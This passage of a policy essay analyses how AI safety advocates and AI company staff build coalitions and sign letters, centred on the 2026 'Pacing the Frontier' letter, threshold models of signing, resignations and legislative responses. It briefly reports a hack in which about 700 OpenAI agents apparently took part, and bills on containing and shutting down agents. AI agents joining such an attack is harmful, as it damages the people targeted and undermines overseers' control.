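Tegmark answers the charge of vagueness by saying that experts can settle the wording once the political will exists. This is a reasonable way to build a large coalition, but it only postpones the argument about details, as do the vague duties in the EU's AI Act.

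Tegmark's link between camps and laws looks weaker now than in 2025, because Anthropic has endorsed California's SB 53 and OpenAI has endorsed Illinois's audit law, both of which are binding. These laws are far less strict than the approval system he describes, so the disagreement is increasingly about how strict a binding rule should be.

A group that demands a ban may also accept a weaker rule. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2025 statement, had registered its support for SB 53 shortly before. On the scale, it asked for something near 10 and accepted something near 3.

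Commenters on Tegmark's post also disagree about whether it matters if a ban is permanent. Several argue that people who want to stop superintelligence forever and people who want to stop it until it is safe should make the same demands today. The difference between them matters more in a negotiation than in a protest, because a conditional ban can turn into an approval system with a very demanding test, and the parties can bargain over that test. The permanent ban that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar said they would propose leaves much less room to bargain.

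In November 2026, the dispute turned to Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety organized a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", and the center reported in its newsletter that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. Tegmark signed, but according to The Next Web so did accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. People who condemn the same company may vote in opposite ways on a bill, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to support for any particular rule.

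### Alliances between different worries

A group can also gain influence by becoming harder to replace. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) urged an alliance between "doomers", who fear that AI could destroy humanity, and "ethicists", who focus on present harms such as surveillance and poor working conditions. They argued that the feud between the two groups was helping industry lobbyists.

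They proposed concentrating on policies that each side could support for its own reasons. They suggested more expertise in government, better ways to measure AI risks, outside audits, a public system for tracking incidents, disclosure by developers and clear liability for harm. California and Illinois have since written several of these into law.

None of these policies would let a government stop a release. Measures that everyone already likes tend to be lenient. In a separate essay, Gutmann and Thompson argue that seeking common ground is often less productive than a classic compromise, in which each side gives up something valuable and still gains overall.

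A broad alliance also changes what a safety group can accept. Allies strengthen a refusal by adding votes that a sponsor cannot easily find elsewhere. But with each added ally, the group also loses more by endorsing a deal that the others oppose. In the example, an alliance that raised this loss from 3 to 5 would result in no law instead of a law at 4.

### Whether stronger demands moved the middle

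The flank experiments offer little evidence that calls for a ban will make licensing or audits look moderate, as many people in AI safety hope. Most AI safety groups make radical demands through ordinary means such as open letters, lobbying and advertisements. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, that combination reduced support for the group making the demand and did not significantly raise support for the moderates. The experiments covered other movements and measured public opinion, so legislators might react differently to demands about AI.

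A demand for a ban changes the vote of a pivotal member at 4 only if it changes what that member wants, perhaps by convincing them that the danger is greater than they thought or that many voters care about it.

The timing of events does not settle whether the people demanding a ban changed legislators' positions. In December 2025, two months after the superintelligence statement, New York's governor removed the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models from the RAISE Act. A year later, Congress had three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models, which suggests that some legislators had changed their positions considerably. But the Hugging Face hack and the midterms had happened by then, and either could explain the change on its own.

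A better test would compare legislators whose constituents campaigned for a ban with similar legislators who faced only milder demands. If the first group moved further toward licensing after the same incidents and election, the case for maximal demands would be much stronger.

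## How AI company staff agree on a common demand

Legislators may give more weight to a warning about AI when it comes from the people who build the systems. But those people cannot enact a rule, and they have no formal procedure for deciding what they want as a group.

AI company staff can affect the outcome of a campaign for binding safety rules. They know about incidents, test results and company plans that legislators would otherwise hear about late or never. Their support makes it harder to dismiss a warning as uninformed. Some own shares valuable enough to help fund a campaign. Staff can also refuse to work on a project, or leave the company.

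Some of these actions, such as resigning or donating, take only one person. Others need a small group that the company cannot replace. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, an essay from November 2026, argues that if a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out, their company would want to negotiate even if the law did not require it.

An open letter usually needs many names, but no rule fixes how many. The signers' majority is informal, and is large enough when readers believe that the view is common among staff. Employees can't propose amendments to a finished letter, as legislators can to a bill. An employee who dislikes one phrase can only sign or stay out, so the wording of the demand decides who joins.

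### Why one early signer matters

In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a model of riots, strikes and other collective behavior in which each person joins once a certain number of others have. That number is the person's threshold.

Suppose ten researchers are considering a public letter. One will sign even if nobody else has. Four others will sign once they see one, two, three and four names respectively, and the remaining five will sign once they see five. Each of the first four signatures prompts the next, and after the fifth, the remaining five researchers sign too.

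Now suppose the researcher who was waiting for one name is on leave. The first researcher signs, but everyone else is waiting for at least two names, so the letter gets only one signature. Nobody has changed their mind, yet an outsider would conclude that almost nobody agreed with the letter. If the missing researcher had been the one waiting for three names, the letter would have gotten three signatures.

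If a second person had been willing to sign alone, the researcher waiting for two names would have signed, and the rest would have followed. Organizers may therefore gain more from recruiting one extra early signer than from persuading several cautious people.

The organizer can also ask for conditional pledges. Each researcher privately tells the organizer how many others must sign before they will. In the example with one researcher on leave, none of the remaining nine needs more than five others, and each would have eight, so the organizer can publish all nine names at once. If too few people pledge, the organizer publishes nothing, and the employer never learns who was willing.

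The organizer can get a similar effect by collecting signatures in private and publishing the names together, so that nobody has to go first in public. Both methods require people to trust the organizer with a secret. Neither can create support that doesn't exist, so if each of the nine needed nine others, none would sign.

Astral Codex Ten applies the same idea to refusing work. Suppose OpenAI's leaders want to build a type of model that is harder to monitor, because they expect Anthropic to build it if they don't. OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike if Anthropic built it. If Anthropic's staff say yes, both groups can refuse to build it without giving the other company an advantage.

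The essay concedes that Meta or the Chinese developer DeepSeek could still build the model. Such a deal might also be borderline legal. American labor law protects workers from dismissal when they act together over working conditions, but they can lose that protection if they strike over something else.

### Three hypothetical wordings

Suppose 1,000 employees of several AI companies would each sign any demand up to the strictest one they support. The numbers in this table are invented.

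| Hypothetical demand | Signatures out of 1,000 | What a legislator learns |
|---|---|---|
| The government should help prepare tools for slowing AI development | 400 | Many staff want the option to slow down |
| The government should slow development if independent tests show that developers are losing control of their models | 150 | Some staff accept a limit on a stated condition |
| The government should impose a binding limit on development now | 30 | A few staff want a limit at once |

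If the organizers publish only the first demand, a legislator cannot tell that 30 of the 400 signers want a binding limit now. If they publish only the third, the legislator may wrongly assume that the other 970 employees oppose any limit.

Because of thresholds, strong wording can lose more signatures than the number of people it offends. In the example of ten researchers, a phrase that offends only the second signer loses nine signatures, because the other eight were waiting, directly or indirectly, for that person to sign.

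### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

Employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on July 28. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

The signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They say society "may need the option to buy time," but competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow them all down together. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development.

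They asked for tools and an international effort. They did not ask for a specific binding law, endorse any of the bills in Congress, or ask any company to slow down at that time.

The letter had 1,134 signatures by the evening of July 28, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,224 the next day, and the software developer Simon Willison reported 1,324 in early August. The count grew only about 17 percent after the first day, so the organizers had probably collected most of the names privately before the public launch.

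The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its other founders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that the company had also helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, CNN's Hadas Gold reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

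### Which phrases widened support

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits three choices with helping employees agree on the letter. Its drafters asked for preparation and left open whether anyone should slow down now, wrote "pace" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", and did not spell out that the danger might include human extinction. Mowshowitz also thinks the phrase "building on work already underway" was meant to appeal to the White House by presenting the request as an extension of its existing policy.

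Some signers added comments that show how much they disagreed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing AI might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Sawyer probably would not have signed a demand for a slowdown, and Achiam might not have either.

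The effect of the wording is hard to measure because nobody offered the same employees a stronger text. None of the chief executives Tegmark invited signed the superintelligence statement of October 2025, but Amodei signed the milder letter in July 2026. The wording is an obvious explanation. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face hack, only a week before the letter, may also have changed some minds.

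### Too little, or too convenient

Mowshowitz argues that no letter could have said more without losing signers. He also quotes criticism from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who called the letter progress but "a far cry from real candor." Soares objected to the words "to realize AI's potential" because AI also has the potential to wipe out humanity. He suspected that the phrase "address emerging risks" would make the public think of recent hacks, while many signers were thinking of extinction.

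Soares would have written in the letter that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control." Mowshowitz preferred this sentence but thought the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures. The letter's vague text postpones an argument about what it means, as with the EU's AI Act.

Other critics accused the signers of virtue signaling, naivety about China and regulatory capture (shaping rules to benefit the regulated companies), according to the AI Daily Brief, a newsletter. Critics also complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

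The signers respond to that last complaint by citing competitive pressure. This pressure is a good reason to want a common rule, but it doesn't show that a company can do nothing by itself. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face hack had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training.

The charge of regulatory capture is hard to assess because the letter proposes no rule that could exclude a rival. It will be easier to assess if governments start building the tools, since OpenAI has said it hopes to help.

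### The two staff letters of 2024

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published the letter *A Right to Warn*. Six of them were anonymous, according to The Hill. The group asked the companies to stop using agreements that barred staff from criticizing them over risks, to support a culture of open criticism, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with company boards, regulators and independent experts.

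The advocacy group UltraViolet later complained that the companies had given the signers no public guarantees. SB 53's whistleblower protections met part of the request, but Governor Newsom's expert group had also recommended such protections, so the letter was at most one of several influences.

In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, a bill that would have set binding rules. Those at OpenAI, Google and Meta did so against their employers' position. Newsom vetoed the bill about three weeks later.

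The July 2026 letter attracted more than ten times as many signers. Its milder request probably helped, as did the support of two major employers, the growth of the industry and two more years of AI progress. The veto also shows the risk of asking one person for one decision, since everyone could see that the request had failed. Nobody can yet say whether the 2026 request has failed, partly because it set no deadline.

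### Resignations and dismissals

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the July letter, publicly resigned. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces his posts, in which he accused Anthropic and his former employer OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." He thought American companies had become more likely to agree on pacing, but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. The letter had requested far less. A signature shows the least that a person will support publicly, which can differ from their ideal point.

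Colleagues were already saying similar things in private, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times. After the resignation, some workers urged their executives to pause development until better safeguards existed. Two other July signers spoke publicly. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and Julie Steele of OpenAI said the companies needed to slow down.

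OpenAI's leaders were also debating the question. Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Altman told staff that OpenAI would slow down alongside its rivals, a conditional pledge from a company rather than an employee. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to go public within a year, and people with knowledge of the matter said the companies feared that agreeing to slow down could break antitrust law.

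Staff who wanted to act disagreed about whether to leave. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that Coxon's posts had more than 100 million views. Someone who leaves can speak more freely but can no longer refuse work or see what the company is doing. In Granovetter's model, resignations may also stall the next internal letter, because the people most willing to quit may be the ones who would sign it first.

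Some who stayed began to organize. That week, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. Astral Codex Ten suggests that organized staff could demand outside evaluators with the same access as employees, or more openness about how much AI is speeding up AI research.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said its investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The three replied in an open letter that they had followed the working norms of the time and that the company's statements had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*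 reports that they also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors. Wang said OpenAI's leaders told the researchers that they strongly agreed with the letter.

Wang had signed the July letter, but neither side has linked that to the dismissal. Whatever the reason for it, such a dismissal can raise the number of signatures other employees want to see before adding their own, for example from five to fifty.

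### Did legislators respond to the letter or to the hack?

The letter appeared in the middle of a series of alarming events, so its own effect is hard to isolate.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face hack |
| July 23 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
| July 28 | Staff publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
| August 26 | Outside researchers publish a review of the hack |
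| September 3 | Sponsors of the state AI laws call for a pacing agreement |
| September 8 | Coxon resigns |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for slower development |
| September 15 | Ten House members urge their leaders to act |

At least one legislator, Representative Josh Gottheimer, endorsed the letter by name. He did so in an August 4 statement, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), after first mentioning the recent hacks. Five weeks later, he and Representative Mike Lawler announced a bill on AI agents, citing the Hugging Face hack. As WLRN describes it, the bill would ask a federal agency to develop ways of finding and controlling agents. It would not create tools for pacing AI research.

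The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act introduced them five days before the letter, so neither bill can be a response to it. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, the ten House members relied in September on the outside review, which found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part in the attack. In *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), Representative Trahan's office also mentions warnings from company leaders and researchers but does not name the letter.

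The sponsors of state AI safety laws came closest to the staff's request when they asked the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement and let independent parties verify it. But in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, Senator Scott Wiener's office attributes the call to new reports about OpenAI's agents and doesn't mention the staff letter.

The content of these responses is another clue. Most of the proposals in Congress up to September concerned better containment, monitoring and shutdown methods, which a hack by itself is a reason to want. The letter, by contrast, was about the pace of automated research. The SAFE AI Act, whose draft appeared in December, would let the government limit that pace, but by then its sponsors had also heard the chief executives call for a slowdown.

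None of these legislators credited the letter with changing the text of a bill, but it may have helped indirectly. John Schulman, a founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Executives who know that their rivals share their worry can propose an agreement with less fear of looking weak.

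Two readers who commented on Mowshowitz's post disagreed about how useful a staff letter is in Washington. One, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said that credible public signals give policymakers political cover to act. The other thought that staff letters work when they put pressure on the signers' own managers. In November 2023, for example, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Altman, and he returned within days. The July 2026 signers wanted the government to act and did not threaten to do anything if it didn't.

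### Whom the signers represent

Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask that compares signers on July 28 with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

In total, about 4 percent of these employees had signed, and half of the signers worked at Anthropic. The percentage is rough because it relies on LinkedIn figures, and it was higher among senior researchers. Those who didn't sign were not necessarily opposed. Some may not have seen the letter, and others may have found it too weak, too strong or too risky to sign.

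Pressure from employers can discourage or encourage signing. Some employees may have signed anonymously because they were afraid to criticize their company. But when the chief executive has signed, as at Anthropic, adding a name takes little courage and may please a manager. Signatures from employees at companies that did not endorse the letter, such as Google and Meta, are therefore somewhat stronger evidence of independent concern.

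Many signers probably also have money at stake. A slowdown could reduce the value of their shares just before a public offering, while rules that burden smaller rivals could increase it. Astral Codex Ten points out that the researchers' jobs are at stake too, since automated AI research would automate them. The warning could still be right, but these interests are a reason for legislators to ask staff for evidence they can check, such as internal test results, instead of relying on the number of signers.

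An anonymous survey of a random sample of staff would measure opinion better than any open letter. Each person could give their view on all three hypothetical demands without waiting for someone else to answer first.
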